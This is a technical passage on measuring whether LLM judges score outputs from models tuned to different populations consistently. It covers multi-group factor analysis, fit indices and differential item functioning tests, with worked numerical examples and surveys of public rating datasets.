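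A study also needs several raters from a group for each output to check whether the judge ranks individual outputs as that group does. Under the same assumptions, a group's average rating for one output has a standard error of about 0.6 points with three raters and 0.3 with ten. Ali and colleagues' data had about three raters per output from all groups combined, and fewer than one Black rater for every two outputs.

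Where groups speak different languages, a poor translation can look like a difference in values. Ali and colleagues had a native speaker check machine translations from English into German, which guards against plain errors but not against a word such as "toxic" being harsher in one language. Having bilingual people rate both versions is a stronger check, because the raters stay the same while the language changes. The judge's instructions need equal care. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the order of the judges from strict to lenient stayed similar in Portuguese (Kendall's τ of .89, where 1 means an identical order) but changed much more in English (.56). Translating a rubric changes it more than paraphrasing does, so it could easily shift scores as well.

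### Outputs on which the groups can disagree

Even a well-designed panel will miss a difference in standards if the outputs it rates don't vary enough to reveal it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies that the researchers had written or selected to express different values, such as a religious and a secular response to grief. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same English prompts, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

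Sampling more replies from a model in the usual way doesn't solve this. Sets of four replies included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Evaluators could use the same request to build a test set for a judge, and add typical replies so that the set also resembles what users see.

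To classify the models' replies, Zhang and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-4o that picks which of two replies better fits a named value. On replies the researchers had labelled, its accuracy ranged from 80% to 91% across the five languages and two dimensions of values. Those replies were designed to express opposing values, so accuracy on ordinary replies may be lower.

The range of accuracy affects comparisons between languages. A true gap of 40 percentage points between two models would appear as 24 points at 80% accuracy and 33 at 91%, by the earlier formula for a judge with equal errors. Such errors also pull scores towards the middle, so they can't explain why the models clustered at one end in English.

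The researchers used the more varied replies to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of replies, and 44% of the judgments come with a written explanation.

### What public datasets can support

Existing datasets could save evaluators much of this work, but each of the best-known ones lacks something. PRISM records how people rated replies in their own chats with language models. HelpSteer2 contains scored assistant replies, and MultiPref contains comparisons by crowdworkers and screened experts. Measuring Hate Speech contains social-media comments that people rated with a detailed rubric.

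| Dataset | What people judged | People per output | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Replies in their own chats | One | No shared outputs |
| HelpSteer2 | Assistant replies, on several attributes | Unknown (merged scores) | No rater identities |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs of replies | Two crowdworkers, two experts | Choices, not criterion scores |
| DICES | Chatbot conversations, for safety | About 103 in its 350-conversation set | No group-tuned models |
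| DEMO | Mostly tweets, comments and emails | About 4 to 9, except in its DICES part | One rating per text from each person |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Social-media comments, on ten criteria | Usually a few | People wrote the texts, not models |
| Community Alignment | Sets of model replies | Ten or more for 2,582 sets | Choices, not criterion scores |

The entries for PRISM and HelpSteer2 are based on Jha, who tried and failed to compare rater groups in both. DICES is the strongest candidate for a shared-output test, because nearly all of its 104 raters judged all 350 conversations in the smaller set. Measuring Hate Speech suits analyses that need many criteria for one construct. MultiPref and Community Alignment can show whose choices a judge reproduces, but a choice between replies doesn't provide the separate score for each criterion that factor analysis requires.

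None of the seven datasets contains outputs from models tuned to different groups, so a crossed design needs new ratings. Before paying for a new panel, evaluators can at least run the judge on DICES. A judge that clearly favours one population's ratings there fails an own-standard test for safety.

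## Testing structure, loadings and intercepts with multi-group factor analysis

Suppose a judge has scored 500 replies from a model tuned to population A and 500 from a model tuned to population B, each on four criteria of emotional awareness. The standard way to test whether the four scores work alike in both sets is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which the statistician Karl Jöreskog proposed in 1971. Researchers fit the same statistical model to both groups, then measure how much worse it fits when they require the criteria to behave identically in each. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) reviews half a century of the method's use with human respondents.

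### The model

For each criterion in each group, the model is

score = intercept + loading × quality + error

The intercept is the expected score when quality is zero, and the loading is how many points the score rises for each unit of quality. The error is whatever else affects the score on that criterion for that output.

Nobody observes quality, so the software has to work backwards from the scores. If the model is right, then within each group

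average score = intercept + loading × average quality

covariance of two criteria = product of their loadings × variance of quality

Covariance measures how much two scores rise and fall together. Criteria that depend heavily on quality move together from one reply to the next, so factor analysis uses the covariances to estimate the loadings. It uses the average scores to estimate the intercepts.

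Quality has no natural unit or zero point. If we double every loading and halve every quality, all the predicted scores stay the same. The same happens if we add 1 to every quality and lower each intercept by its loading. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale, often by setting A's average quality to 0 and its variance to 1. If B has its own loadings and intercepts, they have to fix B's average and variance too, so they can't estimate any difference in quality between A and B. Setting the loadings equal lets them estimate B's variance, and setting the intercepts equal as well lets them estimate B's average. So they can estimate the difference in average quality, which is usually what evaluators want to know, only by assuming that the intercepts are equal.

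Each requirement also adds ways the data can contradict the model. With four criteria, each group supplies ten variances and covariances and four averages, so two groups supply 28 numbers. The least restrictive model estimates 24 parameters from these, which leaves four degrees of freedom. Requiring equal loadings raises this to seven, and adding equal intercepts raises it to ten.

### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

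Configural invariance requires only that the same criteria measure the same factor in both groups. Suppose all four scores rise and fall together in A's replies, but the tone score is unrelated to the other three in B's, perhaps because the judge reacts to dialect when it scores tone. Then the four scores don't measure one quality in B's replies, and evaluators can't compare the two models' emotional awareness at all.

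Language models have failed at this level when taking tests themselves. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave personality questionnaires to GPT-4 and two other models. People's answers to one questionnaire form five clear factors, but the models' answers did not. On another, the models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. A judge could likewise give high scores to everything written in a certain style, so it is worth including a criterion on which a high score is bad, such as whether the reply dismisses the user's feelings.

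Counting factors in each group is a weak test of structure. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) compared human and LLM ratings of AI-generated feedback. One common rule gave four factors for the human ratings and six for the LLM's, which looks like a configural failure, but a second method gave five for both. Confirmatory analysis avoids some of this ambiguity because researchers state the structure in advance and test how well it fits.

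Metric invariance adds the requirement that loadings be equal across groups. Suppose a criterion has an intercept of 1.0 in both groups, but a loading of 0.8 for A's replies and 0.6 for B's. At quality 2 the expected scores are 2.6 and 2.2, a gap of 0.4. At quality 4 they are 4.2 and 3.4, a gap of 0.8. The judge's scores rise less with quality when B's model wrote the reply, so B's model loses the most points on its best replies.

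Researchers cannot compare effects between groups whose loadings differ. If evaluators measured how much extra tuning improves each model, they would find a smaller improvement for B even if the real improvements were the same. Leitgöb and colleagues explain that when metric invariance holds, researchers can compare covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients between groups, but not averages. Comparing the effects of tuning also assumes that extra tuning changes the scores only through quality and not, say, through length.

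The comparison should use unstandardised loadings, which are measured in points per unit of quality. Standardised loadings and reliability coefficients also depend on how much the replies differ in quality, so the same judge looks less reliable on a set of uniformly good replies. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises a published comparison of four judges for treating such a coefficient as a measure of each judge's capability.

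Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. If the loading is 0.8 in both groups but the intercept is 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, replies of quality 3 score 3.4 in A and 3.2 in B, and the gap is the same at every level of quality. The judge ranks B's replies correctly against each other but scores them all 0.2 too low relative to A's, so the difference between the groups' averages on this criterion is wrong by 0.2.

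Ali and colleagues compare tuned models by their average scores, so the gaps they report are valid only if scalar invariance holds. Nobody can test for it in their data because their judge gave only one score per quality.

### Comparing single outputs

Scalar invariance is still not enough for comparing one reply with another. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, asks when two people from different groups with the same total score have the same expected level of the trait. The answer is that the groups must also have the same average level and the same omega, which is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the trait. Sočan's model implies

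expected quality = omega × quality implied by the score + (1 − omega) × group's average quality

where the quality implied by the score is what we would calculate if the score contained no error. Suppose average quality is 3.0 in A and 2.5 in B, and that a reply from each has a total score implying quality 4. With an omega of 0.8, the expected qualities are 3.8 and 3.7. With an omega of 0.5, they are 3.5 and 3.25. A high score from the weaker group is more likely to be partly luck.

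Sočan notes that the effect is small if omega is high and similar in both groups, so evaluators can reduce it by using enough good criteria. They could instead adjust each score towards its group's average, but a content filter that did this would penalise a good post because of who wrote it.

A fourth level, strict invariance, requires equal error variances. Many researchers skip it because averages don't depend on it, but it matters for a filter with a fixed cut-off, as the earlier toxicity example showed.

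### How well the model has to fit

Real scores never fit a model exactly, so researchers must decide how much misfit to tolerate. The oldest measure of misfit is chi-square, which is roughly the distance between the observed and predicted averages and covariances, multiplied by the sample size. If chi-square rises significantly when researchers constrain the loadings to be equal across groups, that counts against metric invariance.

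The trouble is that trivial differences become significant in large samples. A difference that adds 10 to chi-square with 500 outputs adds about 100 with 5,000. This is a bigger problem for judges than for surveys, because a judge can score thousands of outputs cheaply. Most researchers therefore also report two indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index is

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

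where df is the degrees of freedom and the subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which the criteria are unrelated. A CFI of .95 means that the model removes 95% of the baseline's excess misfit. The root mean square error of approximation is

RMSEA = √(G × (χ² − df) / (df × N))

where G is the number of groups and N the total number of outputs. It measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better.

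| Index | Adequate | Good | Largest acceptable change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Above .90 | Above .95 | Fall of .010 |
| RMSEA | Below .08 | Below .05 | Rise of .015 |

The first two columns of cut-offs come from *Measurement Invariance of Screening Measures of Anxiety, Depression, and Level of Functioning*, a study of older Americans in four languages, and the last comes from *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*. These cut-offs are conventions, and researchers vary them. The first study, for example, allows RMSEA to rise by only .010. The second states that there is no consensus on the best indices or cut-offs.

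None of these numbers measures how many points a judge is off. The CFI may barely change when one criterion in a long rubric is badly biased, and it may change a lot because of a harmless difference in a short rubric. It seems better to report the estimated differences in loadings and intercepts alongside the indices, and to check whether those differences are large enough to change the comparison between the models.

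Most judges give whole numbers from 1 to 5, but the model above treats scores as continuous. The ordinal version assumes a continuous response behind each score and four thresholds that divide it into five categories. Scalar invariance then requires equal loadings and thresholds across groups. *Identifying and Minimizing Measurement Invariance among Intersectional Groups* (Gordon, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how treating such scores as continuous, and so ignoring differences in thresholds, affects group averages.

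Suppose a judge treats both groups alike except that B's replies must be better than A's to get a 5. Among replies of equal quality, let the underlying response vary with a standard deviation of 1, and let the top threshold be 1.5 for A and 2.0 for B. When the response averages 0, the judge gives a 5 to 7% of A's replies and 2% of B's, which lowers B's average score by 0.04. When it averages 1.5, the judge gives a 5 to 50% of A's replies and 31% of B's, which lowers B's average by 0.19. A linear model might show this as a slightly lower loading for B. The ordinal model can locate the difference at the top threshold, so an evaluator would know to look for excellent replies that the judge scored 4. Gordon and colleagues also convert their results to probabilities, because most readers can see that 50% against 30% is a large difference and 41% against 39% is a small one.

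### One sequence, step by step

No study appears to have run the full sequence on a judge's scores of group-tuned models, though one could exist outside the recent preprints on LLM judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that research on judges has examined at length whether repeated scoring gives the same result, but has paid limited attention to construct validity (whether the scores measure what they should). *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) comes fairly close. It uses a family of models related to factor analysis to separate differences in quality from measurement error, but checks consistency across variations of the prompt, not across groups of outputs.

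*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) reports a complete sequence of tests on simulated survey respondents. GPT-4o-mini impersonated people in the United Kingdom and filled in questionnaires. The study has no judge, but an evaluator would follow the same statistical steps. In the second of four experiments, 153 simulated men and 178 simulated women answered 25 questions about their competence with information technology, and the researchers tested a six-factor model.

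| Model for simulated men and women | χ² (df) | CFI | Change in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1,114.49 (520) | .954 | |
| Metric | 1,151.36 (539) | .953 | −.001 |
| Scalar | 1,423.97 (558) | .932 | −.021 |
| Strict | 1,455.27 (583) | .931 | −.001 |

The configural model has a good CFI, but its RMSEA of .083 just misses the researchers' own limit of .080. So the same structure fits men and women tolerably, and not as well as the CFI alone suggests. (The paper prints its CFI cut-offs with the inequality reversed, as if lower values were better, but applies them the right way round.)

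Constraining the loadings to be equal lowers the CFI by only .001, which supports metric invariance. However, chi-square rises by 37 for 19 extra degrees of freedom. That increase would be significant evidence against equal loadings at the 1% level, but the estimation method used here requires a correction to the simple chi-square difference.

Constraining the intercepts to be equal lowers the CFI by .021, more than twice Cipriani and colleagues' limit of .010. Judging by the chi-squares, RMSEA rose from about .083 to .097, an increase just within their limit of .015. Their rule requires both indices to pass, so scalar invariance fails. They acknowledge "limited evidence for scalar invariance" but still count invariance across gender as supported. The tiny change in fit at the strict step doesn't justify that conclusion, because the strict model is compared with a scalar model that has already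 failed.

The failure means that simulated men and women with the same overall confidence answered some questions differently. A difference in their average scores could therefore come from those questions rather than from a difference in confidence. If these were a judge's scores for two models, evaluators could compare how strongly quality relates to other variables for each model, but they would have to find the criteria that caused the failure before comparing averages.

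The other three experiments show that a pass doesn't carry over from one questionnaire to another. Two new scales about AI passed at every level when simulated men and women were compared. On a scale about climate change, the CFI was already poor at .827 and fell to .640 when the intercepts were constrained to be equal. The simulating model and the two groups were the same throughout. An evaluator should therefore expect to repeat the test for every rubric, even with a judge that passed on the last one.

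Researchers disagree about whether factor analysis of model-generated data means anything. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, call it "trivial and irrelevant" as a measure of how well language models simulate personality. They argue that human populations often fail invariance tests against each other, so even a very realistic simulation would fail. Cipriani and colleagues raise what seems a more serious problem with their own study, in which the respondents are repeated draws from a single model. They note that treating the randomness between draws as differences between people may be a category error.

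In a factor analysis of judge scores, though, the units are the outputs and the judge is only the instrument. The variation comes from real differences between texts that anyone can read. Bai and colleagues' complaint about excessive sensitivity is also much weaker here, since evaluators want to find small differences between groups. Part of the category error remains, because scoring one reply three times doesn't add replies to the sample. And 500 replies from one tuned model show how a judge treats that model, which may differ from how it treats everything else that population B would write or prefer.

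### When full invariance fails

Full invariance is sometimes possible. In *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers*, Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2017) report that scores on their questionnaire were comparable across ten countries. But Leitgöb and colleagues describe full invariance as rare in survey data, and researchers who don't find it often settle for partial invariance. They let the faulty criteria have different intercepts or loadings in each group, and compare average quality using the criteria that remain equal. The usual rule is that two equal criteria are enough. Simulation studies have disagreed about that rule, but a detailed recent one that Leitgöb and colleagues cite found that partial invariance was enough under various conditions.

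Which criteria researchers free can matter more than how many. Suppose four criteria have loadings of 1 in both groups, and B's replies score lower than A's by 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 on average. If the first two criteria work equally in both groups, B's replies are worse by 0.2 and the judge is 0.6 too strict with B on the last two. If the last two work equally, B's replies are worse by 0.8 and the judge is 0.6 too lenient with B on the first two. Both models free two intercepts and fit equally well, so researchers can't tell from the scores which is right. They face the same choice when they test criteria one at a time.

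The choice of fit index can also determine whether researchers free any parameters. In *Validation of the Cultural Values Scale (CV Scale) in Uganda*, the CFI was .894 with equal loadings and .896 when the intercepts were also held equal, so equal intercepts passed the CFI rule. But chi-square worsened significantly, and the researchers freed two intercepts.

With dozens of groups, exact equality nearly always fails somewhere. Some researchers accept a larger fall in CFI at the metric step. Others use Bayesian approximate invariance, where they assume only that each parameter's differences between groups are small and centred on zero. Leitgöb and colleagues give an example in which the differences have a variance of 0.01, so that 95% of them lie within about 0.2 of zero. That is not obviously small on a five-point scale, and it would just about allow the 0.2 gaps in a loading and an intercept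 from the worked examples above. The method works best when there are many minor differences that cancel out. If one group differs systematically, as when a judge consistently underrates one dialect, the method pulls that group's estimates towards the average and distorts those of the other groups.

The alignment method, which is also approximate, finds the group averages that minimise non-invariance, assuming that most parameters are equal across groups and a few are not. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, used it to reanalyse a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. Configural and metric invariance held, scalar invariance failed, and the software could not find a solution for a partial model. After alignment, 62 of the 68 places changed rank, by a median of three positions.

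Most of the movement in ranks came from dropping two of the survey's four factors rather than from correcting for unequal measurement. Yang and Ma dropped those two because alignment gave usable results only for the others. Dropping them without any alignment also changed 62 ranks. When aligned and unaligned scores were compared on the same two factors, 36 ranks changed, by a median of one position.

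### Whether the standard is too strict

Some social scientists think that invariance testing is too strict. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem with Misconceived Causes*, argue that a failed test doesn't show whether people in different cultures understand the questions differently. They also found that failing the test made no difference to how the measures relate to other variables. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. Yang and Ma recount that the dispute spread to cross-cultural psychology in 2025.

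The critics point out that invariance standards grew out of concern for fairness when schools and employers select individuals, which is a different task from comparing societies. If nearly everyone in a badly governed country denies that the political system works, their answers vary too little for a factor model to fit well, even though the answers may be accurate. Correcting such answers can erase a real difference between countries. The critics prefer to check whether a country's average correlates with outside evidence, such as measures of how well it is governed.

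Some of this applies to LLM judges. If almost all of one model's replies earn a 5, there is little covariance to analyse, and the test may fail for that reason alone. A criterion may also function differently across populations because they express care differently, and an evaluator who wants own-standard fairness would not want to remove that difference.

But ranking models on a common scale, or deciding which posts to block, is much closer to selecting individuals than to describing societies, so the strict standard is appropriate. Evaluators who abandon it need other evidence that the judge measures equally across groups. The critics' alternative requires information from outside the questionnaire, and evaluators need such information even when a judge passes every invariance test.

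### A bias that passes every test

The judge-only layout can't separate a stricter judge from worse outputs, and passing the scalar test doesn't remove that problem. If a judge marks B's outputs down on every criterion by d times the loading, the expected score for B is

intercept + loading × (quality − d)

This is the ordinary model with equal loadings and equal intercepts, applied to outputs whose quality is lower by d. Subtracting a constant from every score does not change the covariances, so chi-square, CFI and RMSEA are the same as if the judge were fair and B's outputs were worse. Scalar invariance holds, but the estimate of B's average quality is too low by d.

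The markdown can go undetected even if it is not exactly proportional. The table compares a proportional markdown (d = 0.5) with a flat deduction of 0.3 points from everything B's model writes.

| Criterion | Loading | Proportional markdown | Uniform markdown | Part of the uniform markdown that looks like lower quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the feeling | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Takes it seriously | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
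| Adapts the advice | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Uses a fitting tone | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The last column comes from lowering B's estimated quality by 0.42, the shift that brings the equal-intercept model closest to the uniform markdown. The remaining discrepancy is at most 0.05 points on any criterion, which would take a large sample to detect. So when the loadings are similar, as they often are in a good rubric, the test can hardly detect uniform strictness towards one group.

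The test also can't detect a proportional change in all the loadings. If the judge responds only three-quarters as strongly to quality in B's outputs on every criterion, a model with equal loadings still fits perfectly, but it makes B's outputs look less varied in quality than they are. The fall from 0.8 to 0.6 in the earlier example is detectable only if the other loadings don't fall in the same proportion.

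Given the halo that Sunkavalli found, we should expect this bias from an LLM judge. If a certain dialect lowers a judge's overall impression of a reply, the judge will take the most points off the criteria that depend most on that impression. Those criteria also have the highest loadings, so the deductions will be close to proportional to the loadings. The invariance test is therefore much better at detecting a judge that mishandles one criterion than one that marks down a whole way of writing.

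To compare groups, evaluators need ratings from a source other than the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* concludes that answering any question about the judge itself requires either gold labels or varied phrasings of the instruction. Varied phrasings show how far the scores depend on wording, but if the judge marks B down under every phrasing, B's lower scores still look like lower quality.

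The fully crossed design provides them. The human raters may also dislike a dialect, but evaluators can at least choose which raters to rely on and ask them to explain a low score.

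## Testing single rubric criteria for differential item functioning

A judge that fails the scalar test scores at least one criterion differently for two models' outputs, but evaluators can't tell which criterion from the failure alone. Exam designers call it differential item functioning (DIF) when a question is unfairly hard for one group of pupils. In a rubric, a criterion has DIF if the judge scores it differently for outputs of equal quality from different groups. To find DIF, evaluators match outputs on quality and then compare the judge's scores one criterion at a time. There are several good ways to compare the scores, but it is harder to decide what to match the outputs on.

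### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

DIF is uniform when a criterion favours the same group by the same amount at every level of quality. For example, a judge shows uniform DIF if it is slightly too strict about tone in all of B's replies, whether poor or excellent. DIF is non-uniform when the advantage changes with quality, for instance if the judge passes too many of B's weak replies but fails too many of its good ones. In factor analysis, uniform DIF corresponds to unequal intercepts and non-uniform DIF to unequal loadings.

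### Yes/no criteria: the Mantel–Haenszel procedure

Evaluators first sort the outputs into bands of similar quality. In each band they count how many of each model's outputs the judge passes and fails on the criterion, and then they combine the bands into a common odds ratio:

common odds ratio = Σ(A passes × B fails / N) / Σ(A fails × B passes / N)

N is the number of outputs in the band. In this invented example, the judge scored 100 outputs from each model in each of three bands.

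| Quality band | A passes | B passes | A passes × B fails | A fails × B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 20 | 30 × 80 = 2,400 | 70 × 20 = 1,400 |
| Middle | 60 | 45 | 60 × 55 = 3,300 | 40 × 45 = 1,800 |
| High | 85 | 75 | 85 × 25 = 2,125 | 15 × 75 = 1,125 |
| Sum | | | 7,825 | 4,325 |

Every band contains 200 outputs, so N cancels and the common odds ratio is 7,825/4,325, or about 1.81. At equal quality, the odds of passing are 1.81 times as high for A's replies as for B's. In a band where the judge passes half of A's replies, it would pass about 36% of B's.

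The testing industry usually converts this ratio to the delta scale:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(common odds ratio) = −1.39

A negative value here means that the criterion favours A. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) gives the conventional cut-offs. In either direction, a delta below 1 is negligible, 1 to 1.5 is moderate, and 1.5 or more is large. The example is therefore a moderate effect if it is statistically significant.

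To test significance, evaluators compare A's passes in each band with the number they would expect if both models had the same pass rate there:

χ² = (|Σ(A passes − expected A passes)| − 0.5)² / Σ(variance of A passes)

A has 5, 7.5 and 5 more passes than expected, 17.5 in all, and the variances add up to about 30. That gives χ² = 9.6 with one degree of freedom (p ≈ 0.002), so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

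The procedure can miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose the judge had passed 45, 60 and 70 of B's outputs instead. It would be too lenient with B's poor outputs and too strict with its good ones, but both sums would come to 6,600, so the common odds ratio would be exactly 1. Evaluators should therefore also check each band separately.

### Five-point scores: ordinal logistic regression

Evaluators could turn a five-point score into a pass or fail, but they would lose information. Ordinal logistic regression uses all five points, and it can use quality as a continuous number instead of in bands. The model is

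log-odds of scoring k or higher = c_k + β₁ × quality + β₂ × group + β₃ × quality × group

Here k runs from 2 to 5, each k has its own constant c_k, and group is 0 for A's outputs and 1 for B's. Evaluators fit the model first with quality alone, then with group added, and then with the interaction between quality and group added. After each addition, they double the increase in log-likelihood and compare it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. If adding group improves the fit, there is evidence of uniform DIF. If adding the interaction improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. A β₂ of −0.59 in the model without the interaction would be as large as the effect in the example above.

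The model assumes that β₂ is the same for every k. The judge described earlier, which applied a stricter standard to B's replies only when awarding a 5, would violate this assumption. A simple check is to run four yes/no regressions, one for each cut between adjacent scores, and see whether the group effect is similar in all of them.

As with chi-square in factor analysis, trivial DIF becomes significant in large samples, so evaluators also need to measure its size. A popular measure is how much R², roughly the share of variation that the model explains, increases when they add the group terms. The cut-offs are unsettled, with one older rule setting the threshold for moderate DIF at 0.13 and another at 0.035. Cichrová and colleagues simulated more than a million data sets and found that the second rule put only 27% of items with uniform DIF in the right size category. They propose cut-offs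 of 0.010 for moderate DIF and 0.021 for large DIF, which put 63% in the right category. These cut-offs are for yes/no items, so they are only a rough guide for five-point scores.

In the simulations, which used sample sizes from 100 to 10,000, logistic regression missed 24% of the items with uniform DIF and 47% of those with non-uniform DIF. With a few hundred outputs, the absence of a flag is weak evidence that an item has no non-uniform DIF.

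Regression can also easily include other graders. *Skewed Score* (2025) presents regression models for automated graders in which a grader can differ from the others on particular items. Evaluators could add a term for the LLM that wrote the output to test whether a judge and human raters disagree more about one LLM's outputs than about the other's.

### Comparing item response models

Both procedures above need a measure of quality before they start. Item response models estimate quality and the properties of each criterion together. A common choice for five-point scores is the graded response model:

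probability of scoring k or higher = σ(a × (quality − b_k))

The discrimination a is analogous to a loading. Each b_k is the quality at which an output has a 50% chance of scoring k or higher. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies this model to judges, but its items are variants of the prompt, such as a paraphrase or a version with a typo. A DIF test would instead use the criteria as items and allow their parameters to differ between groups of outputs.

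Evaluators choose some criteria as anchors and hold their parameters equal in both groups, which puts the groups on the same scale. They then fit the model twice, once with the tested criterion's parameters equal across groups and once with separate parameters for each group. On a five-point criterion, the second model has five extra parameters, one a and four b's. If twice the gain in log-likelihood is too large for a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom, the criterion shows DIF. This test is closely related to the ordinal factor analysis in the previous section, but it examines one criterion at a time.

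Mantel–Haenszel is a sensible first choice for yes/no criteria and small samples, partly because anyone can check it by hand. Ordinal regression suits most five-point rubrics when evaluators have human ratings to match on. Item response models are worth the extra effort when evaluators have many outputs and enough criteria to estimate quality well, or want to know which threshold differs.

### What to match on

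Exam designers usually match people on their total score, but an evaluator who matches outputs on the judge's own total will miss any bias that all the criteria share. If the judge marks B's replies down on every criterion, B's better replies end up in the same band as A's worse ones, and each criterion looks fair. The item response model also misses this bias when it estimates quality from the judge's scores alone.

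Matching on the total also distorts the results when only one criterion is biased. Suppose a judge is biased against B's replies on one of four equally weighted criteria, which lowers their log-odds of passing it by 1. This lowers B's total too, so the test would show a disadvantage for B of roughly 0.75 on that criterion and an advantage of roughly 0.25 on each of the other three. The distortion hardly matters on a long exam, and a common recommendation is to have at least 20 items, but few rubrics have that many.

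The alternative is to match on human ratings, but those contain errors. If B's replies are worse than A's on average, a high rating for one of B's is more likely to be luck, as Sočan's formula showed, so even a perfectly fair judge would score B's replies lower than A's in the same rating band. Sunkavalli had a similar problem with the Brazilian essays. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Errors in the human scores alone could produce this pattern.

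Sunkavalli took English essays that two people had rated, grouped them by the first person's score and compared the judges' scores with the second person's. The judges were still relatively harsh on the better essays in two of the four sets, but the pattern disappeared in one and reversed in the other. Evaluators testing for DIF can likewise match outputs on the scores of half the human raters and keep the other half's scores for comparison. If the second half also scores B's replies lower within the bands, the matching is at least partly at fault.

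In *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for matching by comparing each essay with an altered version of itself. They had GPT-4o score 5,875 student essays before and after altering them with misspellings or Spanish words. The prompt instructed the model to ignore language errors, but its scores still fell on average for all but the weakest quarter of essays. This comparison gives strong evidence about the features they changed. Rewriting works less well for emotional awareness, because changing the wording of a response can change how emotionally aware it is. It also can't test for everything a model learns from one population's ratings.

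### Running the test under each group's ratings

The result can also depend on whose human ratings are used. If raters in A and raters in B disagree about which replies are equally good, they will sort the replies into different bands, and the same judge can show DIF under one set of ratings and not the other. Running the test once with each population's ratings is better than pooling them. These invented results are common odds ratios, where a value above 1 means the judge favours A's model.

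| Criterion | Matched on A's ratings | Matched on B's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the feeling | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Takes it seriously | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Adapts the advice | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Uses a fitting tone | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The first criterion looks fair by both standards. On the second, the judge favours A's model by either population's standard, so the cause is probably the judge or the wording of the criterion rather than a difference in values. The ratios for tone suggest that the judge has adopted A's idea of a fitting tone. That is a fault if the claim under test is own-standard fairness, but not if the claim is shared-standard fairness and the evaluators named A's standard in advance.

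Each population's ratings imply that the judge is too generous to the other population's model on advice, so the judge's standard lies somewhere between the two populations' standards. A platform that needs one compromise policy might accept this, but a judge meant to represent either population should not score this way.

The two runs can also disagree because one population's ratings are noisier, for example if A supplied ten raters per output and B only three. Evaluators should use equal numbers of raters where they can. To test whether the runs differ by more than chance, they can resample the outputs and raters many times, repeat both runs each time and measure how much the difference varies.

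The judge may have introduced the DIF or copied it from people. The R package *aiDIF* (Hait, 2026) can help distinguish the two. *Introduction to aiDIF* explains that the package estimates DIF in human scores, DIF in AI scores, and "differential AI scoring bias", which is how much the change from human to AI scoring differs between groups. If a criterion is 0.3 log-odds units harder for B's outputs under human scoring and 0.9 harder under the judge, the bias is 0.6. If both figures are 0.9, the bias is zero because the judge has reproduced the human pattern.

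The software can estimate how the human and AI scales correspond by assuming that most items have no such bias. If a judge is stricter with B on every criterion, that assumption is false, and the software would count part of the strictness as a difference between the scales. Evaluators still have to choose which population's scores count as the human ones.

### Anchors, and methods that do without them

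The best anchors are criteria that evaluators have reason to trust before they see the judge's scores. For instance, raters from both populations might agree on whether a reply refers to the event the user described, even if they disagree about the reply's tone. An anchor must also measure the same construct as the rest of the rubric, which rules out most purely mechanical checks.

Without such knowledge, researchers often pick anchors from the data. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) looked for questions that became unusually hard or easy for language models in translation. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. This is reasonable for finding such questions, but stable ranks can't rule out a shift that affects all the anchors, because a ranking stays the same if translation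 makes every question harder by an equal amount.

Purification is another way to select anchors. Evaluators start with every criterion as an anchor, test each one, drop those that show DIF and repeat until the set stops changing. This can go wrong when several criteria have DIF, because biased criteria can hide each other's DIF or make fair ones look biased. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that the final p-values aren't valid, because evaluators use the same data to choose the anchors and test the criteria.

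Their own method needs no known anchors. It chooses the difference in average quality between the groups that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. Suppose five criteria respond equally to quality, and B scores lower by 0.3 on four of them and by 1.1 on the fifth. The method attributes 0.3 to quality and leaves a DIF effect of 0.8 on the fifth. It gives valid p-values and confidence intervals if enough criteria are free of DIF.

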